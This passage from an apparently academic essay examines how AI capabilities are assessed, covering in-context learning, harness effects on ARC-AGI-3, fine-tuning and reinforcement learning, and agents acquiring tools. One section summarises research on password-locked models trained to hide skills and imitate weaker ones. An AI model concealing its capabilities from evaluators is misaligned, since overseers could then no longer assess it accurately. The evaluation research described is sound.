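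The IAEA's history is a reason not to expect too much from this kind of grading. An advisory group proposed the numerical detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and Cochran reports that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required. He also finds the one-month goal for plutonium and highly enriched uranium puzzling, because it is longer than the 7–10 days a state would need to make parts from the metal and shorter than the time diplomats would need to stop the programme. An AI developer could similarly test too rarely to catch a new skill, or leave too little time to act on the result. Cochran could identify the problem because the agency had published conversion times and detection goals for him to compare, rather than announcing only that a state "could" build a weapon.

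## Does learning from the prompt add an ability?

A language model often does a task better when the prompt includes solved examples or instructions. Either the model has acquired an ability it lacked, or the prompt has led it to use one it already had.

If prompts only bring out existing skills, the present-competence view is easy to defend, because an assessor who tries enough prompts will find out roughly what the model can do, and the result will hold until somebody changes the weights. If prompts add skills, a model's competence can change whenever a user pastes in a document, and nobody can retest it that often. Prompting would then be the best example for the acquisition view, since it is about the easiest way to acquire a skill. On the graded view, the prompt can be listed among the inputs in either case, but a forecast of what the model could do with other prompts depends on what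 a prompt contributes.

Researchers can change the contents of a prompt to test whether a model uses them as information or only as a hint about which task the user has in mind. Experiments can't settle who or what the bearer of the ability is.

### Wrong labels and meaningless labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models sixteen solved examples followed by a new case, such as a text whose sentiment the model had to label. They then replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones. A model that was learning from the examples how to match texts with labels should have done much worse. Across 26 datasets and six models, scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, though the researchers tested the two largest models on just six of the datasets. In three of four follow-up comparisons, examples with only wrong labels gave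 over 90% of the improvement that correct examples gave.

Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences reduced scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples seem to have supplied mostly the type of text and the set of allowed answers, and training seems to have supplied the rest.

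Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this *task recognition*. They distinguish it from *task learning*, in which the model picks up a new pairing of inputs and labels. If only recognition is at work, it makes no difference which label goes with which input:

$$p(y \mid x_{test}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{test}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

The left side is the probability of answering $y$ to a new input, given examples in which each input $x_i$ comes with its label $y_i$. On the right, the model is given the same inputs and labels, but not which label goes with which input.

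To isolate task learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and removed any description of the task from the prompt. A "3" might stand for a positive review in one test and a negative one in the next, so a model could succeed only by using the pairs of inputs and labels in the prompt. They tested three families of models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat regardless of model size or the number of examples. With arbitrary symbols, small models did badly and hardly improved with more examples, while large ones improved steeply. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with the ordinary labels.

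So the larger models in 2023 could learn a little from their prompts. A model that works out that "3" means a positive review can already tell positive reviews from negative ones, and has learned only a new label. The improvement was also smaller on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues add that they don't know the mechanism, and that a model might be matching the pattern to a concept from its training, a more advanced kind of recognition. Recognition and learning do seem to be distinct processes, since Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that they compete during training, and that stronger competition went with worse in-context learning.

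### A grammar book for Kalamang

A better test would give the model material that could not have been in its training data. Tanzer and colleagues (2023) built a translation test, Machine Translation from One Book, around Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the materials include a full grammar textbook and 375 pairs of sentences. Tanzer and colleagues also prepared shorter extracts of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The results suggested that a model could learn to translate a language from a book in its prompt.

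Google's Gemini team later used the test with models that could take in far more text. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) criticize both studies in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. The original test sets had only 50 short, easy sentences each. In the Gemini study, the person who supplied the human translations was not fluent in Kalamang and also rated the model's translations alongside their own. More importantly, the original test did not separate the book's grammatical explanations from its many example sentences.

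Aycock and colleagues therefore split the book into two parts: the examples and word pairs, which made up less than a fifth of the text, and the explanations, which made up the rest. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested how well it translated 100 sentences. The scores below measure how much a translation's characters and words overlap with those of a reference translation, with 100 as a perfect match.

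| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples and word pairs from the book | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations from the book | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A separate word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |

For translation into English, the examples alone did as well as the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book did better, but its lead shrank to 0.7 points when the examples were laid out neatly with word-by-word glosses. The book's explanations alone raised the score, but less than a plain word list did. Across all prompts, scores rose with the share of the test vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, so the explanations may have helped mainly because they contained Kalamang words.

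The book supplied something the model plainly lacked, so it is hard to describe this as merely reminding the model of a task it knew. In Wu's terms, a model with a grammar book seems to be learning from a description, but this one was learning mostly from examples. A translator who looks up words and imitates similar sentences has a less general skill than one who understands the grammar, and is more likely to fail on a sentence unlike those in the book.

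This is limited evidence. Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old and fairly small model, and the book's author wrote it for linguists rather than learners. Grammatical information also helped with other tasks. The model was best at telling real sentences from scrambled ones and at labelling the parts of words when the prompt combined the examples with a description of the language's features in standard categories, such as word order.

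Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's example sentences. An hour's training on a single graphics processor gave it a score of 34.2 for translation into Kalamang, compared with 34.4 for Gemini with the whole book in its prompt. It did worse when translating into English, at 28.6. Much the same material can therefore produce a similar level of skill whether a model is trained on it or given it in the prompt.

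### Invented laws and new manuals

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026) tested the same ability on a larger scale. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing material that models had almost certainly not seen, such as the complete legal system of an invented country, a new programming language or the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. They also wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on this material. Without the contexts, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

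The comparison shows that nearly all the success depended on information in the prompt. Dou and colleagues say that the *knowledge* is new while the reasoning that uses it comes from the model. That seems about right, and it means both sides have a point. The model can now decide cases under a law it had never seen, but only because it could already reason about laws.

When the models had to find the rules themselves, by working out laws from data or acting in a simulated environment, they solved about 11.8% of the tasks, roughly six percentage points less than when the context stated the rules. Longer contexts also lowered the scores. GPT-5.2 did worse overall than GPT-5.1, so a newer model does not always learn better from its prompt.

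These low percentages come partly from the marking. Each task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer counts as a success only if it meets every one. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each of them 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Many unsuccessful answers also broke formatting instructions, including about a third of GPT-5.1's. But in most failed cases the models ignored or misused the supplied material, so the scores do reflect real trouble learning from it.

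*CL-bench* tested models from 2025, so its scores are probably a poor guide to today's strongest models. Better prompting alone does not seem to make its tasks much easier. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods for helping models with these tasks and found limited gains over putting the whole context in the prompt. It traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to something in the task or context, usually an explicit statement, so the models were mostly missing information they had been given.

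This result gives the acquisition view mixed support. Models acquire usable knowledge from a document in seconds, but in these tests they usually didn't acquire enough to do the task. An assessor who assumed that a model can do whatever its prompt explains would have been wrong about four times out of five.

### Games without instructions

The material in a prompt has usually been prepared by somebody, but ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series that began with Chollet's puzzles, requires the model to gather its own. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting and watching what changes. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to teach the basic moves, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned so far.

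The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people playing for the first time. At launch, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level was

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

with later levels counting for more. A model that needed twice as many actions as the human baseline would score 25% on that level, and one that needed ten times as many would score 1%. Reasoning between moves costs nothing. The baseline was originally the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, now uses the median among players who completed the level, which is easier to match. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 that ARC Prize keeps for its own evaluations, and 55 reserved for a competition.

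In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, up from a previous record of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC Prize's Standard harness. Once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

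That is a remarkable rise in six months, but it again raises the question of whether the model is learning or recognising. The games are new to the model, yet a developer could train it on thousands of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier tests in the series. While solving a puzzle made only of numbers, Gemini 3 referred to the colours that the ARC puzzles assign to those numbers, although its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

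There is some similar evidence about Opus 5. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, where it improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that on a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. It can't have learned them from the game, so it must have recognised the type or guessed well. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained on. The same doubt applies to Astra until someone tests it on kinds of games that developers had no reason to train it on.

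A model may also score low on a game whose rules it could have learned, because it fails to pick out the objects in a grid of numbers. The designers wanted to test reasoning and kept perception simple, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception is the main limit on performance.

### The same weights on two harnesses

On the day it published the 62.7%, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same games, using a different harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable.

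| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures also come from different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the gap. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than its best result on the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The proper comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness.

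OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing the conversation raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support its finding.

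Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, unlike a harness built for a particular game. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known environment with a handmade harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar environment. In that case, most of the skill belonged to whoever built the harness. Chollet makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, but accepts general settings that are open to every user, provided the tester reports them.

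If the ability belongs to the weights, Astra has the ability behind the 99.9% under Harding and Sharadin's definition, which requires reliable success under only one set of background conditions. The 62.7% then shows how much of that ability remains when the model keeps only what it writes down. If the ability belongs to the model in its harness, there are two systems, and one is much better at learning games than the other. Both descriptions fit the results, but a bare statement that "Astra scores 62.7%" or "Astra scores 99.9%" does not, because the same weights produced both scores.

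Which figure to use depends on the purpose. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because it thinks a truly general system should cope with those conditions. The Provider Adapter figure is more useful for forecasting what people will do with Astra, since users can turn on the same features. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with human players, who did not forget their reasoning after each move. ARC Prize is more cautious about another set-up, in which Astra could write and run code. Because the human testers had no such tools, ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

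### What is left when the session ends

The harness results concern what a model keeps from one move to the next. A model that has learned Kalamang from a book in its prompt loses the language when the conversation ends, unless something carries the material over. Wu makes the logical point with two systems that learn the same rule and answer every question about it alike, so no test during the session could tell them apart. When the session ends, one keeps a copy of the rule and the other returns to its starting state.

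High scores on current tests of learning are therefore weak evidence of lasting memory. In ARC-AGI-3, the notes on the Standard harness last for one game, so a score does not show whether playing one game this week would help the model play another next week. About half the tasks in *CL-bench* build on earlier ones, but only within a single conversation. To measure memory across sessions, an assessor would have to teach the model something, end the session, start a new one with only what the system had saved, and test it again. She would also need to test a copy that had never had the lesson, to find out how much of the second performance came from memory.

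A system has at least two ways to save what it has learned. It can keep a file, such as its notes or the original document, and load it into later prompts. This doesn't change the weights, but the model has to interpret the material again each time, and a summary may leave out something that turns out to matter. Alternatively, the developer can train the material into the weights. *SIEVE* (2026) develops a method for doing this from ordinary text. One of its tests uses Kalamang and compares the method with putting the same material in the prompt. Dou and colleagues note that changing the weights takes a lot of computation and may make the model forget other things, while a model can use a new context immediately.

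Wu counts a rule in an external file as just as fully retained as one inside the model. That seems right, at least for risk. If a model needs a document in its prompt to do something dangerous, clearing the prompt offers little protection, because a user can paste the document back in within seconds and a harness can add it automatically at the start of every session.

Where a skill is stored affects who can notice it. A company that hosts a model can check the prompt for a dangerous document, because the document has to be there each time the skill is used. It can also read and delete a file of saved notes. Once someone has trained the same material into the weights, an ordinary-looking request may be enough to use the skill, and every copy of those weights has it.

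## Does further training add an ability or uncover one?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on ten translated sentences from a rare language, and the model then translates the language well. Ten sentences contain very few of the language's words, so the model must have already learned most of the language, and fine-tuning only got it to use what it had learned. If the same improvement took ten million sentences, it would be more natural to say that before fine-tuning the model had only the potential to learn the language.

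On the present-competence view, the original model already had any skill that training uncovers, so an assessor who missed it made a mistake. Only the new model has a skill that training adds, at least for someone who identifies a model with its parameters. The difference also affects forecasts. If training can only uncover skills, other teams should not get much further once a competent team has found what is there, but if it can add them, the next team may do much better with more data or money.

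### Skills hidden behind a password

It is usually hard to tell whether further training added an ability or uncovered one, because nobody knows exactly what the model could do beforehand. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding skills deliberately. They trained models to perform well on harmless tasks, such as programming and mathematics, when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They therefore knew the models had the skills, even though the skills didn't show without the password. They then tried to restore the hidden skills through further training that didn't use the password.

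One account distinguishes *exhibiting* a capability from *possessing* it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt gets the model to exhibit it. A prompt is not reasonable if it effectively supplies the capability, as a French–English dictionary would in a test of translating single French words. By this standard, a model that needs a grammar book to translate Kalamang probably does not possess the ability to translate it.

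On tasks with long answers, training on one good worked example often restored most of the hidden performance, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem often restored skills on other kinds too, even when a different password had locked them.

When the examples were poor, training on them left performance below the hidden level, however many the researchers used. They also tried *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. This recovered most of the skill in programming but did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model solved so few problems that there was little success to reward. In a small artificial task, skills locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to restore as skills locked afterwards.

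Greenblatt and colleagues used fairly small models and had trained them specifically on the skills before hiding those skills. They warn that a skill a model picked up incidentally may be harder to bring out.

### Whether the amount of training marks the boundary

The password experiments show that a little training can restore a hidden skill. But a skill that appears after a little training wasn't necessarily hidden, since a fast learner might pick up something new from a few examples. And if training fails to bring out a skill, the model may still have it. Reinforcement learning often failed to bring out the locked models' skill at mathematics, even though they had it all along.

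Comparing what the training material contains with what the model can do afterwards helps show whether training added an ability or uncovered one. If a model can solve thousands of different programming problems after training on one solved problem, most of the skill must have come from the model, because that one solution does not explain how to solve the others. Chollet's measure of experience reflects the same idea.

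Sometimes a model needs no further training to show an ability. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a capability *latent* if prompting or steering can bring it out, and *absent* if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. *Steering* means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal states while it runs. They compared a small model's internal states before and after the extra training that developers give a model once its main training is over. They then adapted the difference to steer a larger model that had not had the extra training. The larger model's score on a mathematics test rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, higher than the 67.8% scored by the version that had received the extra training.

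The added pattern can hardly have contained much mathematics, so the larger model presumably had most of the skill already. That would still be true if a developer built a similar adjustment permanently into the weights.

### Giving the model many attempts

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Developers use it heavily for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. To compare a model before and after this training, researchers often use *pass@k*, the proportion of problems that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

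$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Here is an invented test with two problems. Before training, the model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Averaging over the two problems gives:

| Attempts allowed (*k*) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

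The trained model does four times as well on a single attempt. With 128 attempts, the untrained model usually solves both problems, but the trained model still solves only the first.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This held in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models were also fairly likely to produce the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach.

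A wrong argument can end in the right number, so Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models had been guessing by reading their reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved. In a set of school-level word problems, the base model had solved 25 of the hardest problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid argument. Guessing is even less likely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests.

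Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, report a similar result for a smaller model. They took 29 school-level problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The model from before training solved all 29 within 64 attempts each, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average.

In another of their experiments, much of the apparent improvement came from the model learning to put its answers in the format the marking program required. After a short period of training, the share of answers that were both correct and in that format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share that were correct in any format changed much less. With 2,000 more steps of training, the share that were correct in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the longer run seems to have improved the reasoning as well.

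A model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts may not have the ability to solve it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random text would eventually contain the answer, but point out that their base models needed only a practical number of attempts. Present competence requires reliability, so training that raises a success rate from 2% to 90% adds a competence, even if the model could already produce every step of the solution. The training matters most to someone who has to rely on the first answer, since anyone who can check answers easily could rerun the base model until it succeeds.

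### Longer training and longer chains

Critics of Yue and colleagues' conclusion reply that researchers may have stopped the training too early. Du and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2025) as evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the method, ProRL. Training normally penalizes the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, and after a few hundred steps this penalty can stop further progress. ProRL periodically replaces the earlier version with a recent one so that the model can keep changing. Longer training is not enough by itself. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), simply extending one run made its programming scores fall sharply, and the researchers had to make a similar reset.

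There is also a reason to expect ordinary reinforcement learning to struggle with problems that the model never solves. A common method gives the model a group of attempts at each problem, and scores attempt *i* by

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ is the group's average, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about 2.6 and each failure scores about −0.4, so training favours whatever the successful attempt did. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

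In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap by teaching models before reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they gave the model worked solutions to about 20 problems that it could rarely or never solve, then used reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts per problem, this method raised the share of problems solved by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model could solve a wider range of problems after training on a stronger model's reasoning.

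After training on a few dozen worked solutions, the model could solve problems that it had previously failed to solve in 256 attempts, within the same number. Either it learned new methods from the solutions, or the training uncovered methods that the earlier attempts had failed to reveal. We cannot tell which just from how little data was needed.

*Select and Improve* (2026) separates teaching by example from reinforcement learning more cleanly, using artificial problems that a model could solve by working forwards or backwards. Some models learned only one strategy from examples, and others learned both. During reinforcement learning, the models with both learned to choose the better one for each problem. Models with a single strategy reached 50 to 60% on harder problems and then stopped improving, because reinforcement learning did not give them the other strategy.

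Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that reinforcement learning can create a new capability out of old ones. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it gets all five right with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises its success on each step to 70%, the chance of solving the whole problem becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A model that seemed unable to solve the problem can now solve it about once in six attempts, although it has only become better at steps it could already do. (The calculation assumes that an error at one step does not affect the others.)

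To test this, they invented four systems of symbols with their own rules of calculation, trained models on single steps, and tested them on problems with two to five steps. The base models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of those problems at least once in eight attempts, with an average success rate of about 60% on the ones they solved. However, the Llama and Gemma models became noticeably worse at some single steps they had previously done well.

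Wang and colleagues treat 128 failures as evidence that the base model lacks the capability. In their own example, a model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, but would have a 90% chance of solving the problem at least once in about 950 attempts. Whether the model appears to have the capability therefore depends on how many attempts it gets. The improvement can still be important, but a claim about a "new" capability has to include the number of attempts and the required success rate, as the graded view recommends.

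On current evidence, reinforcement learning mainly makes existing skills more reliable and combines them, which can lead to results that the original model would almost never have produced. It seems less effective at teaching a method that the model lacks altogether, unless the developer adds examples from elsewhere. But these experiments used small and medium-sized models, and they may not predict the effect of much longer training on the largest ones.

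### Knowledge left out of the training data

A password hides a skill that a model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead withheld the knowledge by removing text related to certain hazardous areas of biology from the training data and training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models did as well on general tests as one trained on unfiltered data. On questions about the removed material, they did no better than chance when given no list of answers to compare.

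The models' ignorance withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards that developers add after training. By comparison, one example was often enough to restore a skill hidden behind a password. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but a difference this large supports the distinction between hiding something and leaving it out.

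However, the filtered models answered questions well when the prompt contained the relevant information. Filtering had removed some of their knowledge but not their ability to read a passage and use it. In Aristotle's terms, the models lacked second potentiality for the missing subject but still had it for reading about that subject.

This differs from the Kalamang experiments, where training and prompting produced similar scores for translation into the language. Here the same kind of text had little effect as training data and a large effect in the prompt, partly because the researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them easily with the right passage at hand. Success therefore showed that the model could find an answer in the passage, which requires much less than expertise. This is more like copying a supplied translation than applying a grammar to new sentences.

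The experiment also measured factual knowledge, using questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. It did not test whether a model could help anyone carry out a dangerous project. Larger models might also relearn faster. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find hazardous information with a search engine, a person could usually find it without the model. They suggest that a company running a model on its servers give only trusted users access to specialised documents, but a developer that publishes the weights can't control what other people put in the prompt.

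Anyone assessing such a model therefore has to find out separately what it knows, how much training it would need to learn the rest, and what it can do with a document. A low score without documents is weak evidence of how well the model would do with them.

### What it costs to improve a trained model

The distinction between adding and uncovering matters less to someone who only wants to know how good a model could become and at what price. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure for improvements that people make after the main training. They call it the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model needed computation *C* for its training, and matching the improved model's score without the improvement would take training with computation *C′*, the gain is

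$$\frac{C'}{C}$$

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from techniques in published papers, where a gain of 5 means that a technique raised the score as much as five times the original training computation would have. Most techniques had gains above 5 on at least some tests, and some had gains above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They estimated that the computation for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Far more people could afford that than could afford to train such a model from scratch.

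Some techniques required no training. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, had a gain above 9 on many tests, although it made each answer about ten times as expensive. The estimates are rough. They came from other people's experiments with models that are now old, and they left out the cost of labour. A gain on one test also does not mean that the model improved equally at everything. Davidson and colleagues did not know how far the gains from different techniques would add up, but they still thought the possible gains were large enough to justify a safety margin.

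An improvement that takes little training may not come from a hidden skill. Toolformer, one of the techniques in their survey, trained a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It had a gain above 20 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, using about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Much of the improvement presumably came from the tools, and the model learned when to use them. Harding and Sharadin suggested that a skill that appears after very little fine-tuning was probably already there. That inference is reasonable when the model works alone, but not when the training connects it to something else that performs part of the task.

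In 2025, OpenAI made an estimate of this kind before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level in both areas. It might have let people do slightly more in biology than other open models did. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

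This was a sensible way to prepare for the release, but OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, and "worst case" is a strong term for the best result one team obtained with 2025 methods. If fine-tuning mostly uncovers skills, a team with OpenAI's resources probably came close to the limit of what the model can do, and the estimate should remain useful for years. But if fine-tuning can add skills, a later team with better data could go well beyond that estimate. The comparison with other open models may stay valid longer, because better fine-tuning methods would probably improve those models too.

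## Can AI systems obtain tools and resources themselves?

Prompts and further training can improve a model's skills, but it may still lack the tools or resources to use them. An agent that knows how to train a neural network can't do so without a suitable computer, and teaching it more will not help. Someone has to give it a computer, or it has to obtain one itself.

The political theorist Peter Morriss describes this difference in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987) as one between *ability*, which is what someone could do if conditions were suitable, and *ableness*, which is what she can do in her actual conditions. A hungry person with no food has the ability to eat but not the ableness.

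A tennis expert without a racquet has the general ability to serve but not the ableness. But if she has money and there is a shop nearby, she can get a racquet within the hour. Her opportunity to serve then depends partly on what she does, not only on luck or other people's generosity. Similarly, an AI agent that can rent a computer when it needs one has opportunities that depend partly on its own actions.

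Buying a racquet gives the expert an opportunity to serve but teaches them nothing, so the ability to buy one is an ordinary ability rather than a second-order ability to serve. Similarly, when an agent obtains a tool, the weights alone gain only an opportunity, but the model together with its equipment gains an ability.

This causes some trouble for the present-competence view, which judges a system with its equipment fixed. An assessor who holds this view can list "can rent a server" among the agent's present competences, but if she stops there, she will miss what the agent can do with the server.

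An agent never creates its opportunities entirely by itself, because it usually needs some tools or resources to get others. To rent a server, it needs an account, money, and someone offering servers. Opportunities can also be scarce in a way that abilities are not. A hundred copies of an agent may all know how to rent the last available server, but only one will get it.

Morriss also warns against a "vehicle fallacy", which reduces power to the resources that provide it. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, accepts the distinction between ability and ableness but argues that this reduction is not a fallacy if we measure resources relative to what other people have. The power of money, for example, depends on how it is distributed. For an AI agent, $1,000 might buy a lot of computation when few people want it and very little when richer customers are bidding. A test that records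 only how much money an agent obtained doesn't show what the agent could do with it.

### Tools that agents write for themselves

Many of the tools an agent uses are programs, and language models can write programs. In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft. It wrote short programs for tasks in the game, kept the ones that worked in a library, and reused them in later tasks. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, from the same year, describes a system in which a strong model wrote small programs that a cheaper model then used on similar problems. In both cases it was fairly easy to check whether a program worked.

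Developers now also give agents "skills", which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples, that the harness makes available to the agent. The name is confusing in a discussion of abilities, because a skill of this kind is closer to a manual and doesn't change the model's weights.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these files help. It tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and software engineering, with three attempts at each task with the files and three without. The files could explain how to handle a type of problem but not contain the answer to the particular task. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

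One task required agents to use river flow records to find places at risk of flooding. Without a skill file, agents improvised a statistical method and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill file that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and explained how to run it, they passed 68.5% of the time. The agents could already do statistics but had not been choosing the right method.

Li and colleagues then had three of the combinations write their own files. In one session, the agent could inspect the task and its surroundings but was told to write a reusable manual instead of solving the task. In a new session, the agent attempted the task using only those files, with no memory of its earlier reasoning.

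| Model and harness | No skill files | Self-written files | Supplied files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written files lowered all three agents' scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while the supplied files raised them considerably. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an earlier release of the benchmark in which self-written files lowered scores by an average of 1.3 points. The results are hard to compare because the set of tasks changed between releases, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, but self-written files showed no benefit in either release.

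Bad manuals were only part of the problem. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini CLI attempts that Li and colleagues examined closely, the agent never opened or mentioned the files. In one of the Claude Code tasks, the agent found a correct solution and set it aside as instructed, but then used up the attempt writing the manual.

Some of the files contained serious mistakes. One gave millimetres as the unit for a set of measurements without any caveat, and the agent that relied on it submitted a mass that was off by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's test was later changed to accept this reading too, so the agent may have been marked too harshly. The file behind the clearest success amounted to an answer key rather than a good manual, because the agent had inspected the task so thoroughly.

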